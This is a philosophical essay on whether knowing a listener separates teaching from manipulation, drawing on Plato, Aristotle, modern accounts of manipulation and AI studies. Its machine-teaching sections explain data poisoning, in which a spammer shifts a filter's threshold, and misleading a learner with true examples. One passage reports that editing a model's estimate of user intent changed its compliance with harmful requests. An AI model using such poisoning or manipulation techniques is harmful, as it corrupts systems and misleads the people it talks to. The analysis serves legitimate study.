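# Whether capability can separate teaching from manipulation, and what follows for AI safety

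## The question and the words it uses

Manipulation is getting people to believe or do things without using force or honest argument. Much of the skill is knowing how the other person thinks, including what she trusts, what she overlooks and what makes her hurry. Good teachers need the same knowledge. If a teacher and a manipulator can know exactly the same things about a listener, something else must separate teaching from manipulation, and philosophers disagree about what it is. AI developers face a version of this problem because their systems talk with very large numbers of people and learn a good deal about human behaviour in training. They can try to limit what a system knows about people, or to control its goals and the means it may use to pursue them.

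Suppose a pupil trusts round numbers and confident speakers, and two people know this about her. One is her tutor, who wants to correct her belief that a price which rises by 50 per cent and then falls by 50 per cent ends up where it began. He starts from 100 because she will follow that easily, takes it up to 150 and down to 75, and speaks without hedging because she would stop following if he hedged. Then he asks her to try it herself with 80, and she gets 60. The other is a swindler selling worthless shares. He tells her just as firmly that 1,000 pounds will be 2,000 by next summer, and she buys the shares.

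Suppose the swindler understands the pupil as well as the tutor does, perhaps because he once taught her himself. Both correctly predicted how she would respond and acted on that prediction.

### The terms

Both men have a *listener model*, which is what an influencer knows or assumes about how a particular person, or people in general, will respond to what he says. The pupil's weakness for round numbers is a fact about one person, but a surgeon may have only a general listener model. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more readily when they hear of a 90 per cent survival rate than when they hear of a 10 per cent fatality rate (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018). A surgeon can use that without knowing anything else about the patient. The definition includes "assumes" because a listener model can be wrong.

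*Capability* is a listener model plus the skill to act on it, whatever the influencer uses it for. A tutor who mumbles despite knowing that the pupil responds to confidence lacks the capability, because he has the listener model but not the skill.

*Means* are the way an influence works on the listener, such as giving evidence, hiding facts or applying pressure. The *aim* is the result the influencer is trying to bring about in the listener, which is a true belief about percentages in one case and a payment for worthless shares in the other. Further motives, such as the tutor's wish to earn his fee, do not count as aims. Means and aim can vary independently. For example, a tutor in a hurry might pressure the pupil into a true belief by saying, perhaps falsely, that everyone else in the class saw the answer at once.

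*Rational persuasion* is influence by reasons and evidence that the listener can examine and reject. The exercise with 80 makes the lesson a fairly clear case of it, since the pupil could have noticed if the tutor had been wrong. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) set a similar condition in the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, where rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the listener examines it.

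*Manipulation* is the hardest of these words to define. Here it means influence that is neither force nor rational persuasion and that people commonly think wrongs the listener. The first half of that definition is too broad by itself. Someone who dresses up for a job interview is trying to make an impression that one day's clothes hardly justify, but few people would call that manipulation. The tactics people call manipulation also have no obvious common feature. Gaslighting is hidden from its target, for example, while someone being nagged knows what is happening. Some philosophers look for the common feature in the means, others in the influencer's aim or respect for the listener's reason, and a minority doubt that any definition will work. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes manipulation as influencing someone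 towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding, but adds that researchers disagree about how to distinguish it from legitimate influence.

The disagreement already affects the tutor example. *Heuristics* are mental shortcuts, such as trusting a confident speaker. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) counts AI as manipulative when it relies on taking advantage of biases and heuristics or on misrepresenting information. On a quick reading, this definition covers the lesson. Akbulut and colleagues give a fuller wording, on which the exploiting must also circumvent or devalue the person's capacity to reason. In the lesson as told, the tutor's firm voice and round number get the pupil to follow the argument. She believes the conclusion because of that argument, which she then repeats on her own in the exercise he sets. If there were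 no exercise and she accepted 75 because the tutor sounded sure, he would be much closer to the swindler, even though her belief would be true.

"Persuasion" also needs qualifying, because its use varies. Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with *rational* persuasion, while Akbulut and colleagues use "persuasion" for any attempt to change beliefs or behaviour, which makes manipulation one kind of persuasion. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents a tool for exposing manipulative tactics in language models, treats the two as overlapping. These differences in vocabulary do little harm. A definition in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) is a bigger problem, because it takes a significant shift of opinion as the sign of "successful persuasion and manipulation". By that measure, models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro succeed more than 80 per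 cent of the time in an experiment on reversing attitudes, and the tutor would count as successful too. A shift of opinion is evidence of capability, but it does not show whether anyone was manipulated. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their own measure of changed minds "persuasive efficacy" and count manipulative tactics separately.

Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, distinguishes psychological manipulation, which works on a person's state of mind, from situational manipulation, which changes the person's circumstances. For example, a party that redraws electoral districts to its own advantage need not change any voter's decision. The comparison with teaching concerns influence on minds, so "manipulation" from here on means psychological manipulation.

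### Knowing the listener and knowing the subject

The tutor knows both that the pupil trusts round numbers and that the answer is 75. A mathematician who had never met the pupil might know only the answer, and might offer a tidy algebraic proof that fails to convince her.

The difference matters because some accounts of manipulation depend on what the speaker knows about the subject. A salesman might have the same listener model as the swindler and make the same pitch in the same words, but sincerely believe that the shares will double. The philosopher Claudia Mills holds that manipulators offer reasons they know to be bad, so on her account the swindler manipulates the pupil and the salesman does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that other philosophers ask whether the reasons really are bad, whatever the speaker thinks of them. On that view, the salesman may be manipulating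 the pupil without realising it.

So the claim that knowledge does not separate the teacher from the manipulator is ambiguous. The example of the salesman does not refute it if it concerns only models of the listener, but it conflicts with Mills's account if it concerns knowledge of every sort. Even on her account, though, knowing the truth about the shares does not make anyone a manipulator, since an honest adviser who warned the pupil against them would know the same thing. On this view, the swindler's offence is how he uses his knowledge, because he presents as a good reason something he knows to be a bad one. What follows concerns only the narrower claim about the listener, since *capability* as defined above excludes knowledge of the subject.

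### What manipulation is, and where to put a safeguard

People often confuse the conceptual question of what makes an influence manipulative with the practical question of where to place a safeguard against manipulation.

Answering the conceptual question does not by itself answer the practical one. Entering a house is burglary, roughly, if the person intends to steal. Householders still fit locks, which stop anyone without a key, whatever their intentions. They do this because intentions are hard to see from inside the house and a lock barely inconveniences honest visitors, not because they misunderstand what burglary is.

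Suppose the pupil's school worries about swindlers. It could keep its notes on pupils confidential, which withholds the listener model, or it could forbid anyone to sell investments on the premises, which is a rule of conduct. Confidential notes might be a sensible precaution even if manipulation isn't defined by what the manipulator knows. Whether they are sensible depends on matters of fact: how much swindlers rely on the notes, how easily they could learn the same things by chatting to the pupil for ten minutes, and how much worse the tutors would teach without the notes. Bengio and colleagues similarly expect that measures against manipulation by AI will probably curtail useful educational applications.

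If a philosopher showed that manipulation does depend on the listener model, that would also leave open whether anyone could remove the listener model from an AI system, and whether the loss would be acceptable.

Under existing rules, the two questions can have different answers. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI practices that deploy subliminal techniques or exploit vulnerabilities only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that tricked a user out of five euros would manipulate him on most definitions, but the provision would probably not cover it. Akbulut and colleagues count manipulative tactics whether or not they cause harm, partly because, before a model is released, testers can observe its behaviour much more reliably than harms that have yet to happen. They also make the conceptual claim that such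 tactics wrong people even when they fail, but their first reason does not depend on this claim.

Some philosophers conclude that work on safeguards can go ahead before anyone agrees on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation and thinks an approximate definition is enough for that purpose. It also cites Anne Barnhill, who would rather identify the particular feature that prompts the complaint and ask whether that feature is objectionable. Noggle gives theory a larger role, saying that answering the theoretical questions will help with practical ones, such as how to make manipulation rarer. This modest claim is probably right. Writing a rule against manipulative tactics requires some idea of which tactics those are, though that idea will not show whether the rule works better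 than withholding information.

The encyclopedia's entry separates the question of how to define manipulation from the moral question of when and why it is wrong. A teacher might manipulate a student into taking a class that later opens careers to her and sharpens her judgement. One can call that manipulation and still hesitate to condemn it. Someone designing a safeguard against manipulation has to decide whether it should stop that teacher too.

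### Why the matter arises for AI

In an AI system, the counterpart of a listener model is a *human model*, the part of the system that represents human psychology, preferences or behaviour. Engineers can build one in, but a system may also acquire one just by learning from human-written text.

There is good evidence that language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn a lot about people in general this way. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. They had GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, simulate how people would answer under each experimental condition, and found that the simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts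 of human judges. The correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted by the time its training data ended, so memory of the results cannot easily explain it. The model did overestimate the size of the effects, by a factor of about two according to Bickley, an economist who wrote a commentary on the study. He warns that predicting people is not the same as understanding them. That is fair, but a listener model in the sense used here needs only the prediction, just as a swindler can know that round numbers work on the pupil without knowing why.

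A model can also learn a good deal about a writer from their text. In *Large language models predict cognition and education*, Wolfram (2025) trained a statistical model on short essays that 11-year-olds had written about their aspirations. From the essays, the model predicted the children's cognitive abilities and other traits about as well as their teachers' assessments did.

It is harder to establish whether a chatbot forms such a picture of the person it is talking to. Researchers often test for one with a *probe*, a simple classifier used to predict a user's age or education from the model's internal activity. Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that such probes reached accuracies of 0.91 to 0.98 on one of Meta's Llama models. But *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) contains a reanalysis in which a classifier did almost as well without a language model, using only short runs of words and letters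 from the conversations. The high scores therefore cannot show that the model represents its user, though it may.

Intervening on the model is a better test. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) compressed a model's apparent picture of the user into a short list of numbers, altered the list and wrote it back into the model. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, this changed answers about the targeted trait 78 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent for a random change of the same size. The edits also changed answers about other traits 37 per cent of the time. More strikingly, altering the model's estimate of the user's intentions changed how readily it complied with the same harmful request. All three models in the study were small by current standards, and the researchers edited only the model's estimate of the user, which may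 be quite wrong.

Some researchers would prefer AI systems to have no such picture. Kumar and Garrabrant, of DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have called for more work on designs that are safe and useful without human models. They suggest that a system trained in a virtual world would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video made by people. Developers used material made by people to train the chatbots that hundreds of millions now use.

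## The argument that the same knowledge serves teacher and manipulator

Suppose the tutor and the swindler are the same man. On Monday he gives the pupil her lesson on percentages. On Tuesday he needs money and sells her worthless shares. He knows no more about her on Tuesday than he did on Monday, and he is no better at using what he knows. The argument that capability does not separate teaching from manipulation can rest on a case like this:

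1. If capability fixed whether someone is teaching or manipulating, two influencers with the same listener model and the same skill could not differ, one teaching and the other manipulating.
2. Two such influencers can differ in that way.
3. So capability does not fix whether someone is teaching or manipulating.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must also reject a premise. Premise 1 only states what "fixed" means. For example, the number of sides fixes whether a polygon is a triangle, so if two polygons have the same number of sides, either both are triangles or neither is.

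The argument depends mainly on premise 2, which is only that such a difference is possible, so one good case is enough. If the tutor and the swindler were two separate men, a critic could object that they never had the same capability, because explaining percentages and selling shares are different skills. The objection is weaker against one man, who has both skills on both days, whichever he is using. The critic would have to say that the man's abilities change overnight, and nothing in the story suggests that they do.

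The case does not show whether teaching and manipulation differ in their means or their aim, because on Tuesday the man both tells a lie and wants the pupil's money.

### Plato and Aristotle

Plato's *Hippias Minor* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1926) contains a version of the argument. Hippias, a teacher who boasts of his learning, holds that Homer made Achilles truthful and Odysseus a liar, and that truthful people and liars are opposites. Socrates responds with an example from arithmetic. Hippias could multiply three by seven hundred faster than anyone, but he could also lie about the answer more reliably than anyone, since an ignorant man trying to give a wrong answer might say 2,100 by accident. So the person most able to tell the truth about calculation is also the most able to lie about it. Hippias agrees that the same is true of geometry and, probably, astronomy. Socrates concludes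 that the truthful man and the liar are the same man, and that Achilles and Odysseus are alike.

Socrates can draw this odd conclusion because Hippias has accepted that the false are "those who are wise and powerful in uttering falsehoods". By that definition, anyone who could lie well is a liar, including an honest accountant. Most readers will think the definition is wrong, and the problem is that it treats the capability to lie as enough to make someone a liar. Hippias later gives a better answer, saying that Odysseus lies voluntarily and by design, whereas Achilles says false things only because the army's misfortune forces him to change his plans. Socrates replies that people who do wrong voluntarily seem to him better than those who do it involuntarily, though he admits that he sometimes thinks the opposite.

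In the first book of the *Republic*, Plato has Socrates use the same reasoning on justice. Socrates argues that whoever is best at guarding a camp is also best at stealing a march on the enemy, so a good keeper of anything is a good thief of it. If the just man is good at keeping money, he must also be good at stealing it, and so he turns out to be a thief. The man Socrates is questioning denies that he meant this. He could accept that an honest treasurer knows how to rob the treasury, as long as he did not also think that honesty is a kind of skill with money.

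In Book 9 of the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle explains why knowledge can serve opposite ends. Heat can only heat, but medicine can produce both health and disease, because medicine is knowledge, and a doctor who knows what health is also knows, by negation, what disease is. In a later chapter, Aristotle adds a point missing from Plato's examples. If the doctor's power alone settled the outcome, he would produce both opposite effects at once, which is impossible, so Aristotle concludes that desire or choice must decide. *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle* (2026) quotes this passage and examines it closely. The passage goes further than the argument in premises, because it implies not only that two doctors with the same knowledge can differ, but also that the knowledge by itself never determines what either of them will do.

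Scholars disagree about what the doctor's power is. Charlotte Witt and Stephen Makin, among others, take it to be a capacity to produce either health or disease. *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle* argues instead that medical knowledge only acquaints the doctor with health and disease, while a separate power, desire, moves him to act. The argument about teaching holds on either reading, but it is simpler on the article's reading, because knowledge and its use then have different sources.

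Aristotle ranks the proper use of medicine above the improper one. In his view, medicine concerns health in its own right and disease only incidentally. The article explains that health is a single condition, the right balance of elements in a body, whereas a body can lack that balance in countless ways that have nothing else in common. One could similarly treat the manipulator as someone who misuses a teacher's knowledge. That would rank teaching above manipulation, but the teacher and the manipulator would still have the same knowledge.

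In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle applies the idea to argument. He contrasts the sophist, a deceptive arguer, with the dialectician, an honest one who is skilled in reasoning about any subject. What makes a man a sophist, he says, is "not his faculty, but his moral purpose". The Greek word for "moral purpose" here is *prohairesis*, which translators render as "choice" in the passage about the doctor. According to a note in the translation on Perseus, an online library of classical texts, the dialectician can use fallacious arguments whenever he pleases, and he becomes a sophist if he does so deliberately. On this reading, the sophist's choice is a choice of bad means, so Aristotle's remark rules out capability as the dividing line but does not show that the speaker's further aim matters.

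Aristotle also expects the objection that skill in speaking can do great harm. He answers that the same objection applies to every good thing except virtue, and especially to the most useful ones, such as strength, wealth and generalship.

On another reading, Aristotle gives the argument less support. Dow (2014) argues in *Proof-Reading Aristotle's Rhetoric* that rhetoric, for Aristotle, is skill in giving listeners proper grounds for conviction. On this view, some manipulative techniques are not rhetoric. Dow contrasts this with the view of Gorgias and Thrasymachus, who taught speaking as a way of producing conviction whether or not listeners should have been convinced. If Dow is right, a critic of premise 2 might say that the tutor and the swindler exercise different skills.

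I think this is mostly a matter of how to describe the skill.

The man in the example still has the skill of giving proper grounds on Tuesday, but he isn't using it. Dow also allows that the orator's expertise includes seeing what an audience will take to be good reasons, whether or not the audience is right, and a swindler needs the same ability. Someone who defines the skill as persuading by proper grounds has included the means in the definition, so the means distinguish the two men.

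### Teaching as an optimisation problem

The argument has a mathematical counterpart in *machine teaching*, the study of how to choose examples that lead a learner to a conclusion picked in advance. In ordinary machine learning, a program starts with data and looks for a rule that fits. In machine teaching, the teacher starts with the rule and looks for data that will produce it. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, set out the general problem. The teacher fixes a target, works out what the learner would conclude from each possible set of examples, and picks the set that gives the smallest value of

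distance between A(D) and the target + η × cost of D

Here D is the set of examples, A is the learner's procedure for drawing conclusions, and A(D) is what the learner concludes from D. The cost might be the number of examples, and η sets how much the cost matters. In this standard form, the teacher has to know A, which is the listener model expressed mathematically, but the target does not have to be true.

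Zhu and colleagues give the example of a geologist who picks rock samples to teach students the difference between igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic rocks. Another of their examples is a spammer facing a filter that keeps adjusting to the mail it receives. If the spammer knows how the filter adjusts, he can send emails designed to shift its threshold until certain spam gets through. This is *data poisoning*, which means corrupting the data a system learns from so that it learns what the attacker wants. Zhu and colleagues treat it as a special case of machine teaching, with the attacker as teacher and the victim as student.

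Besides replacing a true target with a false one, the attacker typically starts from existing training data and tries to keep his alterations small to avoid detection. This need for concealment affects his means, but the procedure A, which represents what he knows about how the learner learns, stays the same. Zhu and colleagues accordingly classify teaching problems separately by how much the teacher knows about the student and by whether the teacher is a friend or a foe.

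### A boundary between 0 and 1

A learner has to classify numbers from 0 to 1 as positive or negative. Numbers of 0.6 or more are positive and the rest are negative, but the learner does not know where the boundary lies. It sees a few labelled examples and puts the boundary midway between the highest negative and the lowest positive among them. A support vector machine, a standard classification method, does the same on a line. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, point out that two examples are enough to teach this learner any boundary, provided they lie at equal distances on either side of the boundary.

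A teacher who wants the learner to get the right answer can show it 0.59, labelled negative, and 0.61, labelled positive. A deceiver who wants it to believe the boundary is at 0.40 can show it 0.1, labelled negative, and 0.7, labelled positive. Both of the deceiver's labels are true, but the learner will class every number from 0.40 up to 0.60 as positive and so get a fifth of the range wrong. The teacher and the deceiver both use the fact that the learner puts the boundary midway between the two examples, and they do the same arithmetic.

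| Shown as negative | Shown as positive | Are the labels true? | Boundary learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.61 | Yes | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | Yes | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.6 | Yes | 0.30 |
| 0.59 | 1 | Yes | 0.795 |
| 0.39 | 0.41 | No, 0.41 is negative | 0.40 |
| 0.85 | 0.95 | No, 0.85 is positive | 0.90 |

Truthful labels restrict the deceiver. The negative example can be anything from 0 to just under 0.6, and the positive one anything from 0.6 to 1, so the midpoint can fall anywhere from 0.3 to just under 0.8. He has to lie to teach a boundary of 0.90, and with false labels he can teach almost any boundary. A ban on false labels would therefore prevent the worst errors but still allow a lot of *paltering*, which is misleading someone by selecting and arranging true statements.

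"Truthful" here means true of the numbers themselves. Zhu and colleagues call a teacher "honest" if the teacher's labels agree with the target. By their definition, a teacher aiming at 0.40 who labels 0.41 positive is honest, although the label is false.

In this example, the palterer, who misleads with true statements, has the greatest need for a detailed model of the learner. Suppose the influencers know only that the learner will never contradict the examples it has seen, and not that it picks the midpoint. The teacher can still get the boundary within 0.01 of the true value by showing 0.59 and 0.61, and the liar can get it equally close to 0.40 by showing 0.39 and 0.41. But after seeing the palterer's examples, 0.1 and 0.7, the learner might put the boundary anywhere between them, so the palterer needs to know the midpoint rule to be confident of 0.40. The teacher needs to know it too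 if the boundary must be exactly 0.60. Liu and Zhu show that no finite number of examples can pin down an exact boundary on a line for a learner that merely keeps every consistent possibility open.

An influencer who controls the examples also needs very few of them. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a learner needs on the order of 1,000 random examples to place such a boundary to within 0.001, or about 10 if it can choose which numbers to ask about. A teacher who knows the answer needs two, as does a liar who wants to teach a wrong answer.

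The learner in this example is easier to fool than most people. It does not register that it has been shown nothing between 0.1 and 0.7, as a human pupil might, and it cannot ask about 0.5. Zhu and colleagues note that most work on machine teaching assumes a student that does not expect to be taught, and they also note that a potential victim can adopt defences. The example therefore shows that one piece of knowledge can serve both purposes, but not that people are equally easy to lead towards truth and falsehood. Aristotle thought people are easier to lead towards truth, because true things are practically always easier to prove and to believe, and a later section looks at experiments on this question. Premise 2 is compatible with his view, since it requires only that the same capability can sometimes serve either purpose.

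### What the argument leaves open

Manipulation may still require a listener model. An arsonist and someone lighting a candle can both use matches, but an arsonist with no other way to start a fire needs them. Similarly, the swindler might fail if he knew nothing about how the pupil, or anyone else, responds to what people say. The argument compares influencers who have the same capability, so it doesn't cover those who lack it.

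Research on machine teaching suggests that an influencer can at least start with very little knowledge of the listener. Zhu and colleagues describe a teacher who treats the student as a black box, supplies some data, measures how far the result is from the target and tries again. A teacher with partial knowledge can question the student and use the answers to refine his picture of how it learns. Attackers can use both methods. But an influencer who remembers what worked has begun to build a model of the listener, so these methods may show only that he can acquire one along the way. If he needs such a model, withholding it could prevent manipulation. A later section considers this safeguard.

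Capability may also make manipulation more likely. Imagine that, of 100 people who barely know the pupil, one tries to swindle her, and that of 100 who know her well, five do. The argument is still sound, because 95 people know her well and don't try to swindle her, but her parents would have a reason to be careful about who gets to know her. Someone who can predict her responses is more likely to succeed, and so perhaps more tempted to try. The harm may also be greater. Aristotle defends the power of speech by comparing it with strength and generalship, but concedes that a man who uses such things wrongly can inflict the greatest of injuries.

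Finally, a listener model may contain parts that only a manipulator needs. The argument treats the model as a single package that the teacher and the manipulator either share or do not, but a real model contains many separate pieces of information. If some are useless for teaching, a school could delete them from its notes on pupils and its tutors would teach as well as before.

Teachers as well as manipulators need to know about people's biases. This knowledge looks like the best candidate for telling the two apart, since exploiting biases is a large part of what people complain about in manipulators, but a tutor uses it too. The pupil thinks that a percentage fall and an equal percentage rise cancel out. A swindler who knows this can tell her, truthfully, that a share fell by 50 per cent last year and has risen by 50 per cent since. She will conclude that the early investors have their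 money back, when they have lost a quarter of it. The tutor needs to know about the same mistake to correct it. Otherwise, he might spend the hour on something she already understands.

A simple calculation from machine teaching shows the same thing. *Ridge regression* is a method of estimating a slope that pulls every estimate towards zero. From a single point (x, y), it estimates the slope as xy / (x² + λ), where λ is the strength of the pull. Suppose that y is really equal to x, so that the true slope is 1, and that λ is 1. A learner shown the true point (1, 1) will estimate the slope as one half, so someone who wants it to underestimate the slope can simply show it the truth. Zhu and colleagues show that a teacher who knows about the pull can compensate by showing the learner the false point (1, 2), which leads it to the correct slope of 1. The teacher has to know the strength of the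 bias as well as its direction, because if λ were 2, the same point would give an estimate of two thirds.

Here a false example produces a true belief, and Zhu and colleagues remark that teaching with false labels may raise ethical questions in education. A teacher who wanted to avoid false labels could use the true point (10, 10), which brings the estimate to about 0.99. He would also be relying on his knowledge of the bias, since without it he would have no reason to prefer that point to (1, 1).

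Aristotle defends the study of persuasion on similar grounds. He says a speaker should be able to argue both sides of a question to see the facts clearly and to refute anyone who argues unfairly. Even knowing how to deceive without being noticed can help with defense. According to Zhu and colleagues, someone who understands the best poisoning attacks can build a system that flags the training data most likely to have been attacked, so that human analysts know what to check.

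So knowledge of biases is needed for more than manipulation. The same reply works for almost any weakness, because anyone who knows about it can warn the person who has it. But the reply shows only that such knowledge has some good use, which may have little to do with the task at hand. A therapist might need to know what a pupil is most ashamed of, and a blackmailer would want to know it too. Her mathematics tutor can teach her percentages well without it, and the school would lose very little by keeping it out of his notes.

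## Accounts that define manipulation by its means

If a tutor and a swindler can know the same things about a pupil, the difference between them may lie in what they do to her. Many philosophers look for the difference there. Some think a manipulator bypasses a person's reasoning, others that he hides his influence, and others that he puts her under pressure.

The surgeon from the opening section can describe an operation by its survival rate or its fatality rate. Her case is a good test of these views because both descriptions are true. Suppose she thinks the operation is her patient's best chance and knows that people are more likely to agree when they hear the survival rate, so she tells him that 90 per cent of patients survive.

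Some people would excuse the surgeon because she had to say something, and even if she gave both figures, one would have to come first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some defenders of *nudges*, subtle influences meant to steer people towards better choices, argue this way. The encyclopedia replies with the example of a man on a crowded train who can't avoid bumping into people, and who takes the opportunity to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Having to bump into people does not excuse his choice to bump the rival. Similarly, the surgeon had to choose some wording, but she did not have to choose it for its effect on the patient.

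### Bypassing reason

Gorin (2014) writes in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* that if philosophers have a dominant view of manipulation, it is that the manipulator intentionally bypasses or subverts the other person's rational capacities. Gorin goes on to question this view. A simple example of bypassing someone's rational capacities would be a message that flashed by too fast to see but made people buy Coke. It would change what they did without giving them anything to think about. Real subliminal messages, hypnosis and conditioning are almost certainly much less effective, but the imaginary message is a clear case of manipulation.

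The philosopher Eric Cave extends the idea to unconscious motives. He distinguishes a person's *concerns*, her conscious attitudes in favour of something, from her unconscious motives, and he calls influencing her through the unconscious ones "motive manipulation". In one of his examples, someone has grudgingly agreed to see a play with a companion. When they are halfway to the theatre, he triggers his companion's unconscious compulsion to check the stove so that they miss the opening.

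Not all manipulation works like this, and Cave does not claim that it does. Someone who exaggerates the benefits of a choice, or threatens to sulk, gives the other person something to deliberate about, even if it is something bad. A definition that required manipulation to bypass deliberation completely would exclude most of what people complain about. It would also fail to count the surgeon as a manipulator, because the patient hears the figure, understands it and weighs it against his conscious wish to live.

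Joseph Raz defines manipulation more loosely. Unlike coercion, he says, it leaves a person's options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". This could mean that the manipulator brings something other than reasons into the person's deliberation. On that reading, the surgeon seems to be manipulating the patient. A 90 per cent survival rate and a 10 per cent fatality rate are the same fact, so if the choice between them changes the patient's decision, it does so without giving him a reason.

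But many influences of this kind seem acceptable. A smoker who already knows that cigarettes cause cancer learns nothing new from a photograph of a tumour on the packet, but the photograph may get him to stop, and it is not obviously manipulative. Moral arguments often work similarly. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks the listener to imagine how it would feel to be treated the same way. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds cases that have little to do with emotion. People accept much of what others tell them at face value because they trust the source, and they often choose sensibly by picking the option they recognise. Neither process involves conscious deliberation, and someone who relies on either to influence people need not be manipulating them.

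The best reply is to widen the idea of reason to include emotions. Fear is an appropriate response to something that may kill you, so the photograph may only help the smoker feel the fear that the facts warrant. This seems right, but the account now has to say which emotional appeals are appropriate and which are manipulative. As the encyclopedia points out, that is close to the question that "bypassing reason" was supposed to answer. Some philosophers ask instead whether an influence makes the person worse at responding to reasons, which the next section covers.

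The wider account also makes the surgeon harder to judge. If talk of death leads patients to overrate a small risk, the gentler wording may bring this patient's fear closer to what the risk warrants. The surgeon would then resemble the teacher in the ridge regression example, who offsets a bias he knows the learner has. But if the gentler wording makes patients underrate the risk, she is adding to an error. More people agree to the operation when they hear the survival rate, but that does not show which wording gives them the more accurate impression.

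With the same listener model, the surgeon could instead give both figures and ask the patient to picture ten people having the operation, one of whom dies. She would choose those words because she knows how each figure affects patients when given alone. Someone who thinks the first surgeon bypassed the patient's reason would not make that objection to the second, although both know exactly the same things about patients. In the stove case, a friend who knew about the compulsion could likewise suggest checking the stove before they left the house.

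Cave's account does implicitly require the manipulator to know, or at least suspect, something about the other person that she does not know herself, though. Nobody can set out to use a motive without some idea that it exists, and the person who has this motive is unaware of it. On this account, motive manipulation therefore requires a listener model, but the friend who suggests checking the stove early has the same model.

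### Hidden influence

The political theorist Alan Ware suggested in 1981 that people are manipulated when they do not know or understand how someone is influencing them. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum give the best-known recent version of this view in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) and related work, where they hold that manipulation is hidden influence, meaning influence the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of.

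This account explains why people who discover that someone has manipulated them often feel like puppets. It also separates manipulation from coercion, since a robber has to make sure his victim understands the threat. And it sensibly implies that the frightening photographs on cigarette packets aren't manipulative, because smokers can see that they are meant to frighten them.

Whether the surgeon manipulates her patient depends on what has to be hidden. Klenk lists some possibilities, including the outcome the influencer wants, the psychological mechanism and the way the influence was produced. If the surgeon has already recommended the operation, the patient knows what outcome she wants. He probably does not know that her choice of figure makes him more likely to agree, so the mechanism is hidden. A rule about how the influence was produced would not apply to her, but it would make any unlabelled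 chatbot text manipulative, whatever its content.

Other versions focus on intentions. Radim Belohrad says that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. He could say that a surgeon manipulates a patient if she claims to be neutral and then picks the figure that will get the patient to consent, but not if she openly recommends the operation.

The hardest cases for all these versions are tactics that nobody hides. A teenager who asks for a new phone every evening is open about what he wants and how he is trying to get it. Gregory Whitfield also emphasises hidden intentions, but requires only that the manipulator could plausibly deny them. The teenager couldn't, and his nagging may still work. Anne Barnhill describes a father who repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she takes a trip to New York. He knows that this will make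 her feel guilty, and she cancels the trip, though his tactic can be entirely obvious to her.

Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* collects several cases of this kind. In one, from Gorin, two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of drunkenness, and he doesn't hide that he wants her to relapse. In another, an expert in online marketing sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She recognises the technique and tries to ignore it, but she begins to doubt her plan not to have children.

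A defender of the hidden-influence account can reply that these people were not manipulated. Either the daughter could not resist her father's pleading, in which case he coerced her, or she could have resisted and gave in, perhaps for a bad reason. In both cases she knew what was moving her, so she could take it into account. Klenk thinks this reply raises a real difficulty for anyone who believes manipulation can be open. If the target willingly goes along with an influence she can see, it is hard to say what is wrong with the influence, and if she goes along unwillingly, it begins to look like coercion.

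The reply works fairly well for the daughter, who might reasonably consider her parents' distress. It works much less well for the recovering alcoholic. Her colleague makes no threat, and he describes pleasures she had already decided to give up. Saying that she merely acted on a bad reason leaves out that he chose the temptation because he knew she would find it hard to resist. Most people would call this manipulation, and the hidden-influence account can exclude it only by using the word more narrowly than they do.

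Klenk also objects that the account makes manipulation depend on whether the target notices it. For example, a car salesman might invite a buyer to think how impressed his colleagues will be when they see him in an expensive car. If the buyer sees through this, the influence is no longer hidden, so on this account there was no manipulation. Klenk finds this odd because whether an action is manipulative should depend on what the manipulator does. He also worries that the account would encourage governments to teach the public to spot manipulation when they should be regulating the manipulators.

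These objections are less damaging than the open cases. Deception is much the same, since a lie that nobody believes is only an attempt to deceive, and people who accept this do not usually blame the victims of successful lies. A defender could also define manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence, which would cover the salesman, though Klenk notes that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reject that option. It still would not cover the teenager, because he isn't trying to hide anything.

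The verdict can change in two ways while the surgeon's listener model stays the same. She could tell the patient that she is giving him the survival rate because people find it more reassuring, and that it means one patient in ten dies. She would then be using the same knowledge openly. Or she could say exactly what she said before to a different patient, who teaches statistics and spots the framing immediately. She would not have manipulated him, although her knowledge, words and purpose are the same. In the second case, the verdict depends partly on what the listener knows, which the surgeon may not know.

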